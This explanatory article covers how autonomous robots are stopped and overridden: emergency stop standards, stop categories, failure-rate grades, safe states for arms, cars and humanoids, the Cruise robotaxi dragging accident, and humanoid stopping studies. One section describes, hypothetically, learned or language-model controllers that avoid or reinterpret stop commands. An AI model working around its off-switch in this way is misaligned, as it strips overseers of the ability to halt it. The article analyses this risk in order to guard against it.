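# Stopping and Overriding Autonomous Robots: Emergency Stops, Spoken Commands and Kill Switches

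## What an override does and how it can fail

An override is a command channel that takes precedence over a robot's own controller, so that a person can halt or redirect the machine whatever it is doing. The most familiar kind is the red emergency stop button on a factory robot. Others include radio remotes, spoken stop words, remote operators' consoles and lockable power switches, and people tend to call all of them "kill switches". Machinery safety engineers, who write standards for buttons, wiring and brakes, work mostly separately from AI researchers, who study whether a machine that learns or plans will interfere with its own off-switch.

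Suppose a warehouse robot with an arm on a wheeled base is carrying a crate down an aisle towards a woman kneeling to read a label. She looks up and shouts "stop". For the shout to stop the robot, a microphone and a speech recogniser must pick the word out of the noise, some logic must classify it as a command, and something must brake the motors or cut their power.

Every override has this chain of detecting, deciding and acting. ISO 13850 is the emergency stop standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), divides emergency stop equipment into input, processing and output elements. In a diagram in the first edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), the output end includes the power switches, valves, clutches and brakes that carry out the stop, even if the machine also uses them in normal work, so a worn brake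 is a fault in the override.

The chain also takes time. Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, the recogniser and the logic together take 0.4 seconds, and the brakes slow the base by 1.5 metres per second every second. The robot covers 0.6 metres before braking begins and another 0.75 metres while it brakes. It also travels further in the time the woman takes to notice it.

### Kinds of stop

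The woman wants an emergency stop, in which a person sees danger and takes one deliberate action to avert it. Under the 2015 edition of ISO 13850, the stop then holds until someone resets it by hand. No start command may take effect before the reset, and the reset itself must not start the machine. ISO defines an emergency stop device as a manually actuated control, so on a literal reading a shout does not qualify, and a microphone can supplement the button but cannot replace it.

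A laser scanner on the base might have halted the robot before she spoke. That would be a protective stop, which a safeguard starts automatically. On Omron's LD series of mobile robots, according to the manual on ManualsLib, it differs from an emergency stop only in that motor power returns by itself after two seconds, whereas after an emergency stop a person must press the ON button. This makes sense because, although a scanner can detect that someone has moved away, nothing on the robot can detect that whatever alarmed the person at the button is over.

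A normal stop ends ordinary work. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, requires a control that brings the machine safely to a complete halt and has priority over the start controls. ISO's standard for industrial robots, *Robotics*, has separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops. It covers the warehouse robot's arm but not the hazards of its moving base, and it excludes household robots and any robot that the public can approach.

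Remote takeover lets the person at the console move the robot as well as stop it. For autonomous mobile machines, the Machinery Regulation limits a remote supervisor to stopping the machine, starting it or moving it to a safe position, and only while the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or through cameras. The stop button carries no such condition. Pressing it requires very little knowledge of the robot's surroundings, while sending the robot to a new place requires knowing what is there.

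Permanent disabling means that no ordinary reset will restart the robot. The nearest equivalent in machinery law is the isolator, a switch that separates the machine from all its energy sources and that a worker can lock in the off position. A plain stop is no substitute for an isolator. *Safeguarding Equipment and Protecting Employees from Amputations*, published by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), describes a worker who turned off a roof-tile conveyor, removed the guard and began servicing the chain drive without locking the power out. Someone else started the conveyor, and the worker lost several fingers. ISO also notes that an emergency stop does not count as a way to prevent unexpected start-up.

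### Stop categories

Engineers also classify stops by what happens to the motors' power. The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, and robot arms made by Universal Robots use all three.

A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, as Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains. The company uses this stop when the arm exceeds a safety limit or when the safety circuits detect a fault in themselves. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered until they bring the arm to rest along its path, then cuts the power. Pressing the red button triggers this stop, according to Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ*. A category 2 stop halts the arm and keeps the power on to hold it in position, while the safety system checks that it stays still. A person triggers this stop by breaking a light curtain, a row of light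 beams across the entrance to the robot's area.

The same emergency stop button can produce a different kind of stop on another machine. On one ABB industrial arm, the emergency stop is category 0 by default, but the customer can change it. The first edition of ISO 13850 allowed only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, because ISO required the stop to remove power from the motors. Removing power suits an arm bolted to the floor much better than a two-legged robot, which falls over when its legs lose power.

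### Why the emergency stop is only a supplement

ISO 13850 requires the emergency stop to be available at all times and to override every other function in every operating mode, but it must not interfere with other protective functions such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. Yet ISO classes it as a "complementary protective measure" and forbids designers to use it in place of guards and other safeguards. The 1996 edition called it a backup, for example for when something else has failed.

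OSHA explains that an emergency stop neither detects a person in danger nor keeps anyone out of it. It does nothing until somebody recognises the hazard and acts, and by then the hazard already exists. The woman in the aisle has to look up before she can use it. If she is wearing ear defenders and facing the shelf, even a well-designed stop circuit won't help her, but a scanner on the robot's base would still work.

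Some machines need no emergency stop. ISO 13850 exempts those on which a stop would not reduce the risk. Under the Machinery Regulation, this can be because the device would either not shorten the stopping time or not allow the special measures that the danger calls for. OSHA describes a clutch on some power presses that, once engaged, cannot be disengaged until the press completes its stroke, so a stop command given mid-stroke has no effect. In one OSHA case, a man accidentally stepped on the pedal of such a press while his hand was between the dies, and he lost the hand at the wrist. A guard would have saved his hand, but a stop button within his reach would not have. On a machine where a stop never helps, an emergency stop button may even do harm, because people will rely on it.

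The 2015 edition also requires a design in which nobody has to weigh the effects before pressing the emergency stop. Someone who sees a colleague in danger should not have to wonder whether the robot's arm will drop its load. The designer must make sure beforehand that stopping creates no additional hazard. ISO gives the example of a magnetic chuck, which holds a workpiece by magnetism and may have to stay on after everything else has stopped.

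### Missed stops and false stops

An override can fail in two ways. The robot may not carry out a stop command, which is a missed stop, or it may halt when nobody intended or needed it to, which is a false stop.

Suppose a speech recogniser scores every sound from 0 to 1 for its likeness to "stop", and the robot halts at any score above 0.9. A woman in a dust mask shouts "stop", but her shout scores 0.7 and the robot keeps moving towards her. If the designer lowers the threshold to 0.6, the robot will halt at her shout, but it will also halt when somebody in the next aisle calls out "top shelf". With the same equipment, moving the threshold reduces either missed commands or false stops while increasing the other. A better microphone could reduce both.

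People also trigger emergency stop buttons by accident, by leaning on them or knocking them with a trolley. A raised collar around the button helps prevent this but makes the button harder to hit in a hurry. J. J. Keller (2025), an American publisher on workplace compliance, reports that OSHA has cited employers for fitting such collars. OSHA accepts a collar only if it leaves a clear area 120 millimetres across, centred on the button, in which nothing stands higher than the pressed button. The European Commission has published a similar view on the older Machinery Directive. It considers a full collar unacceptable in principle, though tests could show that a particular one is suitable. Both regulators prefer some false stops to a button that is hard to reach in an emergency.

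With radio links, the trade-off between missed and false stops depends on timing. According to Lundteigen (2026) in *Machine Safety*, EU law requires an automatic stop whenever the correct signal from a wireless control doesn't arrive. This rule prevents a missed stop when the link fails, but causes a false stop when the link is only briefly interrupted. Waiting longer before treating the signal as lost reduces false stops, but lets a robot that has lost contact travel further.

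False stops can do harm, so designers should limit them. If a robot halts twenty times a shift for no reason, its operators have a strong motive to tape over the scanner or unplug the microphone, and the robot will then miss every stop on that channel. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1, the main standard for safety-related control systems, requires designers to minimise any motive for defeating a safety function, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers.

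### PFHD and performance level

Engineers usually compare overrides by their PFHD, the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. BSI (2023), the British standards body, explains that a failure is dangerous if it stops a safety function from operating when required or makes it less likely to operate. A relay whose contacts weld shut, keeping the motor on when someone presses the stop button, has failed dangerously, but a broken wire that halts the robot is not a dangerous failure. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 renamed the quantity "average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour" and shortened the abbreviation to PFH. DGUV says this change has no technical effect.

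The performance level, or PL, sorts these numbers into five grades from a to e. The ranges below come from *PL (Performance Level)*, a page by the safety sensor maker Keyence. The last column shows each range as the average time between dangerous failures for a machine running continuously.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 to 11 years |
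| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

A fleet of a thousand robots at the boundary between d and e would have about one dangerous failure a year.

A grade applies to one safety function, not to the whole robot. The manual for Omron's LD robots on ManualsLib lists 3.33 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for the emergency stop, which is PL e, and 6.33 × 10⁻⁷ for the laser detection of people, which is PL d. The emergency stop's failure rate is about nineteen times lower, but this does not mean it protects people nineteen times as well, because the rate does not account for whether someone notices the danger and presses the button.

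PFHD also does not count false stops, or cases where a working speech recogniser mishears a shout, because in those cases no component has failed. A recogniser connected to a PL e stop circuit could therefore still miss one shout in ten. For spoken stop commands, a measured rate of missed commands matters at least as much as the PL of the circuit.

### Controllers that learn or plan

Everything so far applies to a robot that runs fixed code, in which a programmer has specified how the robot responds to a stop input. The rest of the program has no way to work around the stop. A bug can block a stop, but the bug does not depend on what the robot would gain by continuing.

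A learned policy is a controller that has been trained to choose actions that earn a high score. If people interrupted the robot during training and each interruption lowered its score, training may have favoured behaviour that made interruptions rarer, such as keeping away from the person who holds the remote. A controller built on a language model, an AI system that works by producing text, may treat the word "stop" as more text to interpret alongside its task, and may conclude that the speaker meant "stop after this crate". Neither case requires a wish to survive, only that the stop has become an event the controller can predict and plan around.

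The reliability figures assume that failures occur independently of emergencies. A relay, for example, wears out regardless of whether anyone is about to press the button. A controller that plans ways to avoid being stopped would violate this assumption by causing stops to fail when people try to stop it, and component failure rates would not reveal the problem.

The rules only partly address robots run by learned controllers. The Machinery Regulation requires that machines with "self-evolving behaviour" stay within their defined task and movement space and that people can correct them at all times. It also requires that nothing prevent a machine from stopping once the stop command has been given. But DGUV points out that ISO 13849-1, the standard an engineer would consult for how to meet such requirements, has no specific requirements for AI software. The obvious precaution is to keep the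 learned controller out of the chain between the stop command and the brakes. If a shouted command reaches the brakes only through the language model driving the robot, the model that the person is trying to overrule also controls whether the robot stops.

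## Choosing what the robot does when told to stop

Designing an override starts with choosing the safe state, the condition the robot should reach and hold after a stop. This choice comes before any choice of button or microphone because it determines what the stop command has to do. If the robot is safe with its power off, the command only has to cut the power, but otherwise it has to start a manoeuvre that the motors, sensors and software must complete during the emergency.

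Engineers call a machine fail-passive if its safe state needs neither power nor computation. Such a machine stays safe if its battery dies or its computer crashes. Many robots are not fail-passive, although machinery standards mostly assume they are. The table below compares six robots. Its stop categories come from a machinery standard, so they apply to the drone and the car only by analogy.

| Robot | Effect of cutting power at once | Safe state | Closest stop category |
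|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm holding a load | Brakes lock the joints, but some grippers drop the load | Arm still, gripper shut | 1 |
| Wheeled warehouse robot | Rolls on, or brakes hard enough to tip a tall load | Stationary, brakes on | 1 |
| Drone in flight | Falls | On the ground, rotors off | 1 |
| Driverless car | Rolls on unless a backup system brakes | Stationary, in park | 1 |
| Four-legged robot | Drops to the floor | Sitting, motors off | 1 |
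| Humanoid | Falls over | Standing in balance, motors on | 2 |

### Arms and wheeled bases

Most industrial arms have brakes that springs press shut and electricity holds open, so cutting the power locks every joint. The load may be less secure, since a suction gripper can let go when its pump stops. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group at the engineering association IEEE, cites ISO guidance that losing power should not make a robot lose its load. A designer can achieve this with a gripper that a spring holds closed, or with a valve that traps the vacuum. The arm can then make a category 1 stop, in which the motors slow it before the power is cut, so the load swings less than it would if the brakes clamped at full speed.

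If the arm has pinned somebody against a table, brakes that lock its joints will keep that person trapped. The designer therefore also needs to provide a way to move the stopped arm, such as a manual brake release.

Suppose the warehouse robot loses power while carrying its crate at 1.5 metres per second, and only friction slows it, by 0.2 metres per second every second. It will roll for 5.6 metres. Spring-loaded brakes on the wheels prevent this, but if they grip too hard, a tall crate may topple onto the woman in front of the robot. In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the base at a rate the load can tolerate, and the spring brakes then hold it still, even on a ramp. Cutting the power at once is still a useful backup if the motors don't respond.

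### A robot with two stops

A designer can give a robot different responses for different emergencies. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (Lenz, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot with two levels of stop. The robot has two arms on a wheeled base, weighs about 140 kilograms and copies the movements of a distant operator wearing a virtual-reality headset.

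A wireless remote triggers the software stop. The arms, including a third that carries the head, hold their position under power, while the base loses drive power so that a person can push the robot away. A separate button on the robot cuts battery power, which shuts down the control computer and all the motors and sensors.

The software stop therefore puts the arms and the base in different safe states. The arms stay powered, so they do not sag, and they switch to a mode meant for guiding them by hand. The base is unpowered, so a person can push it. This suits the flat floors that the robot drives on, but on a ramp the base could roll away.

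The software stop needs a working controller. The battery switch works even if the controller has failed, but it also turns off the cameras the operator uses to see the scene.

The operator needs protection too, because their arms are strapped to a second pair of robot arms that transmit forces. These robot arms have the same two stops. The software stop holds them in place and lets the support crew move them by pressing a button. The other stop cuts their power, and mechanical brakes lock the joints. The crew would want the software stop to free an operator with a twisted wrist, and the power cut if a software fault made the arms thrash about.

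The arms also stop by themselves, for instance after hitting an object at high speed. Lenz and colleagues changed the firmware so that the arms restart automatically after such a stop, but not while the manual emergency stop is active.

### Drones and cars

A quadcopter that loses power 20 metres up hits the ground two seconds later at about 70 kilometres per hour. Hovering is better, but it drains the battery, so it can only be a pause before landing. Landing and then switching off the rotors resembles a category 1 stop. But if someone's hand is near the rotors just before take-off, the drone should cut power at once. A single stop command for both situations has to take height into account, so the height sensor is part of the override.

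Engineers call a driverless car's safe state a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the name is misleading, because it refers to a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, but not necessarily to the lowest level available. A car that has stopped in a live traffic lane may be more dangerous than one that has continued to the kerb.

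In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, the robotaxi company Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ranked its cars' responses by how much of the car still worked (Cruise, 2024). If a malfunction threatens the car's ability to drive, the car pulls over. If it has lost part of its main driving system, it slows gradually while avoiding places such as intersections. If it has lost all of that system, it stops quickly in its lane. This order is sensible because a car with more faults has to attempt less. But it relies on the car being able to detect its own condition, and Cruise's cars followed separate rules after a collision.

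### The Cruise accident

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The engineering consultancy Exponent used the Cruise car's recorded data to reconstruct what happened next, and Cruise included the reconstruction in its filing.

The car began to brake a quarter of a second before it reached the woman, hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and ran over her with its left front wheel. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. At 1.83 seconds it started moving again to pull over, and it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It made its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact.

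Cruise's software chose how to respond to a collision partly from where on the car the impact occurred. Just before the impact, the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, could detect only the woman's raised leg. The software therefore located her beside the car and classified a frontal collision as a side collision. Instead of making an emergency stop, as it would have for a frontal collision of this kind, it chose to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map showed the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the car set off to find a better position.

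The car never recognised that a person was underneath it. Her body resisted the car's motion and made a wheel slip. The software treated the slip as a malfunction and stopped the car. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Nobody could have intervened between the two movements, which were a twentieth of a second apart. Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their approval before it moved again. Exponent likewise concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

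Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) announced a recall of the collision software on 950 vehicles and described an update that would have kept the car stationary. Cruise had estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's account needs some caution because the company later admitted giving federal investigators a false record of the crash, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office in San Francisco. The timings are more trustworthy because Exponent inspected the recorded data itself.

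There are good reasons for a car to pull over after a collision. Other drivers may hit a car stopped in the road, and a blocked lane delays ambulances. Cruise's cars had already caused friction with the city by getting in the way of emergency crews. After a minor collision, such as a scraped door, pulling over is probably the right choice.

But pulling over is safe only if the car knows what is around and underneath it, and that knowledge is least reliable just after a collision. In this accident, the woman was largely hidden from the lidar because she was so close to the car. The car needs to know much less to stay where it is. A better default would be to stay put after any collision that might involve a person until somebody has looked, even though this would block lanes more often.

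### Why a walking robot falls

A humanoid, unlike a wheeled robot, cannot stay still by doing nothing. To stand, it has to keep its centre of mass above the area its feet enclose on the floor. When it walks, its centre of mass keeps moving beyond the foot it is standing on, and it has to take the next step to avoid falling. If the motors lose power, its knees also fold. According to the *Emergency Halt Procedure* in the documentation for Kangaroo, a legged robot, pressing the emergency stop makes its legs go limp and the robot collapse.

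Brakes on the joints would keep the knees from folding, but the robot could still tip over. Prather and Keller write that designers must generally assume a locked pose is unstable, even though unpowered, braked joints are a normal safe state for a fixed arm. They put the average weight of current humanoids at 66 kilograms, which is enough to trap a small child or an elderly person.

A simple model shows how quickly this happens. Treat the robot as a single mass at height h on a stiff, weightless leg. If the mass starts at rest a small distance x₀ beyond the point on which the leg pivots, then after t seconds the distance is

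x(t) = x₀ cosh(t/τ), where τ = √(h/g)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, and cosh is a function that soon grows almost exponentially. For a mass at a height of 0.8 metres, τ is about 0.29 seconds. An offset of 5 centimetres becomes 15 centimetres in half a second, and the robot hits the floor in a little over a second.

Kangaroo's manual tells users to keep clear of the robot and to secure it with a crane or another support before they press the button. This can work in a laboratory, but in a factory workers would have to check for a crane before stopping the robot, and ISO 13850 rules out that kind of hesitation.

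Four-legged robots have a better option, which is to sit down before the power is cut. In Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, a software interface for the company's robot Spot, a program can either cut motor power immediately or let the robot stop and sit down first. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* recommends sitting down where possible, because an abrupt cut makes the robot drop. Once Spot is sitting, it is in a fail-passive state and needs no further control. The robot needs some room to stop, however. For another four-legged robot, the RBQ, Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* advises allowing about one metre on flat ground and more on slopes or uneven floors.

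A humanoid could in principle kneel or sit before losing power. That would take longer than standing still, and the robot might fall on the way down. In both studies of humanoid stopping discussed below, the robot stays on its feet.

### Measuring a humanoid's stop

Machinery standards treat removing power as the way to make a machine safe, but a humanoid's safe state depends on software that keeps it balanced. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a Siemens study, calls this mismatch the "fail-passive gap".

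To find out where certification fails, they built a small work cell, 3 metres by 1.5 metres, in which a Unitree G1 humanoid carried a one-inch cube between two stations. A light curtain guarded the open side. The curtain and an emergency stop button were connected to a safety controller built from certified parts, which sent stop messages to the robot wirelessly. An ordinary computer on the robot received each message and triggered the walking software to halt the robot while keeping it balanced.

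Engineers can use established methods to assess every part of the chain until the message leaves the safety controller. In a comparable Siemens emergency stop for conventional machines, the last link is a pair of contactors, heavy-duty switches that cut the motors' power. Their estimated rate is 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, well within PL e. In the G1, the last link is a standard computer and the manufacturer's walking software, and there is no failure rate for either. A better button or a second light curtain would not make this link more reliable.

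The robot also accounts for most of the delay. The light curtain takes 11 milliseconds to detect a person. The safety controller and its input take up to 50 milliseconds, the wireless link usually 30 to 39, and the robot's computer up to 20 to receive the message. The robot then takes 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. Ding and colleagues give a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds.

That total is slightly optimistic because it assumes the wireless link takes its usual time. The cell's watchdog, a timer that triggers a stop when expected messages fail to arrive, allows up to 192 milliseconds, which raises the total to about 1.27 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed safety engineers assume when they position a light curtain, covers about 2 metres in that time, which is more than the width of the cell.

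The researchers also tested what happens when the robot loses contact with the safety controller. They interrupted communication in four ways, three times each: switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting an antenna, unplugging the wired connection and stopping the safety controller's processor. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

This shows that a humanoid can stop without a fall when its link fails, but 12 trials are too few to give a good estimate of how often it will. A robot that fell in one stop out of ten would get through 12 trials without a fall about 28% of the time. Ding and colleagues also planned 20 to 30 trials of each of several other situations, such as a person walking through the light curtain or pressing the button while the robot is walking, but have not yet reported the results. They leave a full measurement of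 stopping distance to a later study.

### Why the phase of the step matters

How long a humanoid takes to stop depends on when in its step the command arrives. With both feet on the floor, the robot has a large area of support and can slow down quickly. If one foot is in the air, it usually has to finish the step before stopping, because its body is already moving past the foot on the floor.

In the same simple model, a robot whose centre of mass moves forward at speed v can come to rest only if it can place its weight on a point vτ ahead of that mass, which engineers call the capture point. At 0.8 metres per second, with the centre of mass 0.8 metres up, the capture point is 23 centimetres ahead. If the foot on the floor reaches only 15 centimetres ahead, the robot has to put the other foot down further forward before it can stop. If that foot needs another 0.3 seconds to land, no controller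 can bring the robot to rest any sooner.

Ding and colleagues point out that stopping too abruptly can itself knock a humanoid off balance, so braking harder does not help. Walking more slowly helps because it keeps the capture point closer. At 0.4 metres per second, the capture point in this example is only 11 centimetres ahead, within reach of the foot already on the floor. Ding and colleagues recommend limiting the robot's speed so that it can always recover, and basing the safety distance on the slower, single-leg stop.

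A balancing robot can still fall after it comes to a standstill, because it needs its battery, sensors and balancing software to stay upright. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the halt to a category 1 stop. Category 2 seems a better match because the motors keep their power, but the first edition of ISO 13850 did not allow category 2 for an emergency stop. Prather and Keller conclude that designers can reduce the hazard of a balancing robot falling but cannot eliminate it. ISO is drafting a separate standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1.

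### Predicting whether a stop will work

A humanoid cannot stop safely from every position, so it would be useful to know in advance when it can. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, presents PRISM, a method that trains a neural network to predict this.

The prediction concerns a particular fallback controller, a fixed routine that takes over on a stop command and brings the robot to its safe state. Here the routine moves a Unitree G1 into an upright stance with both feet on the floor and its arms in a set posture. For each state x of the robot, which includes its position and the angles of its joints, the network estimates

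V(x) = the probability that, if the stop begins in state x, the robot reaches the stance within a time limit and has no failure on the way

A failure is a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint pushed past its limit. Control engineers call the probability of reaching a safe state without a failure on the way a reach-avoid probability, because the robot has to reach one set of states while avoiding another. A robot that hits a conveyor and then stands up straight has not stopped safely.

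No one can calculate this probability exactly for a robot with 29 joints, and testing it on hardware would break robots. Sun and colleagues therefore recorded a G1 as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it away and put it down. They loaded moments from these recordings into a simulator and triggered the fallback controller at each one. They labelled a moment safe if the simulated robot reached the stance without incident, and unsafe if it fell or hit something. They then trained the network to predict these labels, using a method that rewards it for outputting the underlying probability rather than just a yes or a no.

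Most moments in a run are easy to classify, so labelling them all wastes simulation time. After each round of training, PRISM identifies the kinds of moments on which the network made its largest errors and samples them more densely in the next round. In simulation, a network trained on 7,339 moments chosen this way recognised 87.9% of unsafe states, compared with 78.3% for one trained on a similar number of evenly spaced moments.

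On five recorded runs of the real robot that were not used in training, the network correctly classified 94.1% of unsafe states and 70.0% of safe states. The positions came from the real robot but the labels came from simulated stops, so the test shows that the network can predict the simulator's results. It did not check whether the simulator correctly predicts the physical robot's falls and collisions.

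One reason for doubt is that a monitor trained for one factory floor might miss many unsafe states on another. When Sun and colleagues increased the simulated friction, the share of unsafe states that the network recognised dropped from 88.8% to 74.7%. On a grippier floor the feet cannot slip slightly during a sudden stop, so the robot's momentum tips it over the edge of its feet.

A more worrying result in the labels is that the simulated stop failed in about 35% of evenly spaced moments from the real robot's runs. In the simulation experiments, stops usually failed because the arms hit something while the legs stood still. The fallback controller moves the arms to a set posture without knowing where the conveyor is. A controller that fails this often needs improving before a monitor is added. Holding the arms where they were, as the NimbRo robot does, might avoid many of these collisions,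 though a humanoid sometimes needs its arms for balance. Sun and colleagues suggest using the failures to refine the fallback controller.

### Where to set the monitor's threshold

The monitor compares its probability with a threshold to make a decision. As in a speech recogniser, the choice of threshold involves a trade-off between missed alarms and false alarms. Sun and colleagues tested six thresholds in simulation.

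| Threshold | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 99.4% | 38.0% |
| 0.49 | 98.4% | 21.4% |
| 0.51 | 96.5% | 11.7% |
| 0.53 | 94.1% | 6.4% |
| 0.55 | 89.1% | 3.2% |
| 0.57 | 81.5% | 1.1% |

In these results, a lower threshold makes the robot more cautious. The paper's formal definition implies the opposite, because the robot stops when its estimated chance of a safe stop is below the threshold. The results would make sense if the experiment applied the threshold to the chance of failure instead.

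The real robot's results are worse than this table suggests. When each monitor recognised 94.1% of unsafe states, the simulated one wrongly flagged 6.4% of safe states and the real robot's wrongly flagged 30%. Part of the difference may come from the simulated monitor's more densely sampled data. If 35% of moments are unsafe, as in the training data, then out of 1,000 moments the real robot's monitor would flag 329 of the 350 unsafe ones and miss 21. It would also flag 195 of the 650 safe ones. If every flag stopped the robot, it would get little work done.

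It is also unclear what the robot should do when the monitor raises an alarm. Sun and colleagues propose triggering the fallback controller. But an alarm means the fallback controller will probably fail, so this helps only if the alarm comes early enough for the stop to still work. If the robot's arm is already inside the conveyor, withdrawing it before stopping could be safer.

The same reasoning becomes dangerous when a person has pressed the stop button. If the monitor could postpone the stop until the robot was in a better position, a false alarm would cause a missed stop. A monitor that keeps the robot out of bad positions beforehand avoids this problem.

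### Does the monitor meet SIL 2?

Sun and colleagues claim that their monitor meets the requirements of SIL 2 because it recognises more than 99% of unsafe states at the most cautious threshold. SIL stands for safety integrity level, a scale similar to performance levels. According to Prather and Keller, ISO's standard for industrial robots typically requires SIL 2 or PL d for the safety functions that guard against the highest risks.

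For a safety function in frequent or continuous use, SIL 2 means between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Classification accuracy is the share of test cases that the network got right, so to convert it to an hourly failure rate, an engineer would have to know how often the robot enters an unsafe state. If the robot did so ten times an hour and the monitor missed 0.62% of these occasions, as in its best simulation result, it would miss 0.062 per hour, or about one every 16 hours. That rate is some 62,000 times the upper limit for SIL 2.

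The claim would make more sense for a safety function that has to act no more than once a year. For such functions, SIL 2 means failing in between one in 100 and one in 1,000 cases, and 99% accuracy is at the edge of that range. But this monitor checks a walking robot continuously and finds unsafe states in every run, so that range does not apply to it. The 99% figure also comes from simulation, while the result for the real robot was 94.1%. Even a perfect test score would not cover a crashed computer or a broken sensor, which a SIL assessment has to include.

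The later Siemens study does not support the claim either. In it, Ding and colleagues write that a learned monitor of this kind can reduce the remaining risk but does not by itself provide a failure rate that an assessor could certify. Three of the study's four writers had also worked on PRISM.

A failure rate per hour may not be the best measure of this hazard. Prather and Keller argue that it suits components that wear out, whereas a humanoid can fall even when every component is working, because of what it was doing and the floor it was standing on. They recommend measuring how often the robot succeeds at particular tasks under stated conditions. To test a stop this way, engineers would trigger it many times in each phase of the robot's step, with and without a load and on different floors, and count the falls and collisions.

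## Building the button and the radio link

A stop command has to get from a person's hand to the brakes and bring the robot to its chosen safe state, even if a wire has broken or a switch has jammed. The most established way to do this is to wire a red button to the switches that supply power to the motors. A radio link has to do the same job as those wires.

### A hardwired stop, step by step

Suppose the warehouse robot has an emergency stop button on its base and the woman in the aisle hits it. The button latches, meaning it stays down until someone twists or pulls it back out. Without the latch, the stop signal would end as soon as she took her hand away.

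Pressing the button pushes apart two pairs of electrical contacts. A rigid link joins them to the button, so the force of the press can separate contacts that have stuck together, which a spring might fail to do. Engineers call this direct opening action. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2015) recommends it for electrical emergency stops. A touchscreen has no such contacts, so it cannot serve as an emergency stop, according to Control Design's *What are the different acceptable types of e-stop devices?* A touchscreen could also lose power when somebody needs it.

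The European Commission also rejects the flap stop, a yellow flap with a red button on it that covers the ordinary start and stop buttons on some small machines, such as bench drills. Hitting the flap pushes in the stop button behind it, but if someone leaves the flap open, there is no emergency stop to hit.

Each pair of contacts has its own circuit, and current flows through both circuits while the robot is allowed to run. Pressing the button interrupts both. A cut wire or a loose plug also interrupts the current, so these faults stop the robot unnecessarily rather than preventing a stop. The second circuit guards against faults that keep current flowing. If a crushed cable lets current bypass one pair of contacts, that circuit stays live when the woman presses the button, but the other still goes dead.

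The circuits lead to a safety relay or a safety controller, a computer designed to detect its own faults. The relay or controller stops the robot if either circuit goes dead. If only one does, it also blocks a restart until someone repairs the circuit that stayed live.

The safety controller cuts the power by opening two contactors wired in series, so either one can cut it alone. A single contactor might fail to open, because its contacts can weld together when they switch a large current. Each contactor also has a small extra contact that shows whether the main ones have opened. If one contactor has welded, the other still stops the robot, and the controller blocks the next start. Without this check, the robot could run for years on one working contactor, with the fault unnoticed until that one welded too. The electronics distributor DigiKey describes a demonstration system that monitors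 a motor's contactors for this fault.

For a category 1 stop, the controller first signals the motors to slow down and starts a timer. When the timer runs out, the contactors open whether or not the motors have slowed.

The separate start command after a reset guards against the robot moving while the person who released the button is still beside it. According to *ISO13850*, a guide from the Japanese switch maker IDEC, the standard also requires the machine's instructions to include finding out why the button was pressed before anyone releases it.

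The start button can also fail, for instance by jamming in the pressed position. Siemens' *Emergency stop with monitored start in Category 4 according to EN 954-1* (2005) presents a circuit in which the relay responds only to a new press, so a jammed or taped-down button has no effect.

None of this protects a second worker whom the person at the start button cannot see. IDEC suggests an emergency stop button that takes padlocks. Each worker who enters the danger zone presses the button, fits a padlock and keeps the key, so nobody can release the button until everyone has come out.

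### Adding up the failure rates

Ding and colleagues reproduce the failure rates for each part of the conventional Siemens emergency stop with which they compared their humanoid.

| Part of the chain | Equipment | Dangerous failures per hour | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 12% |
| Evaluation | Safety controller, with its inputs and outputs | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 68% |
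| Reaction | Two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 20% |
| Whole function | | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | |

The total corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years of continuous running. This is slightly better than the range for PL e in the earlier table, but it counts as PL e because there is no higher grade. IDEC notes that ISO 13850 requires only PL c for an emergency stop, and even the best stop in that grade would fail dangerously about 136 times as often.

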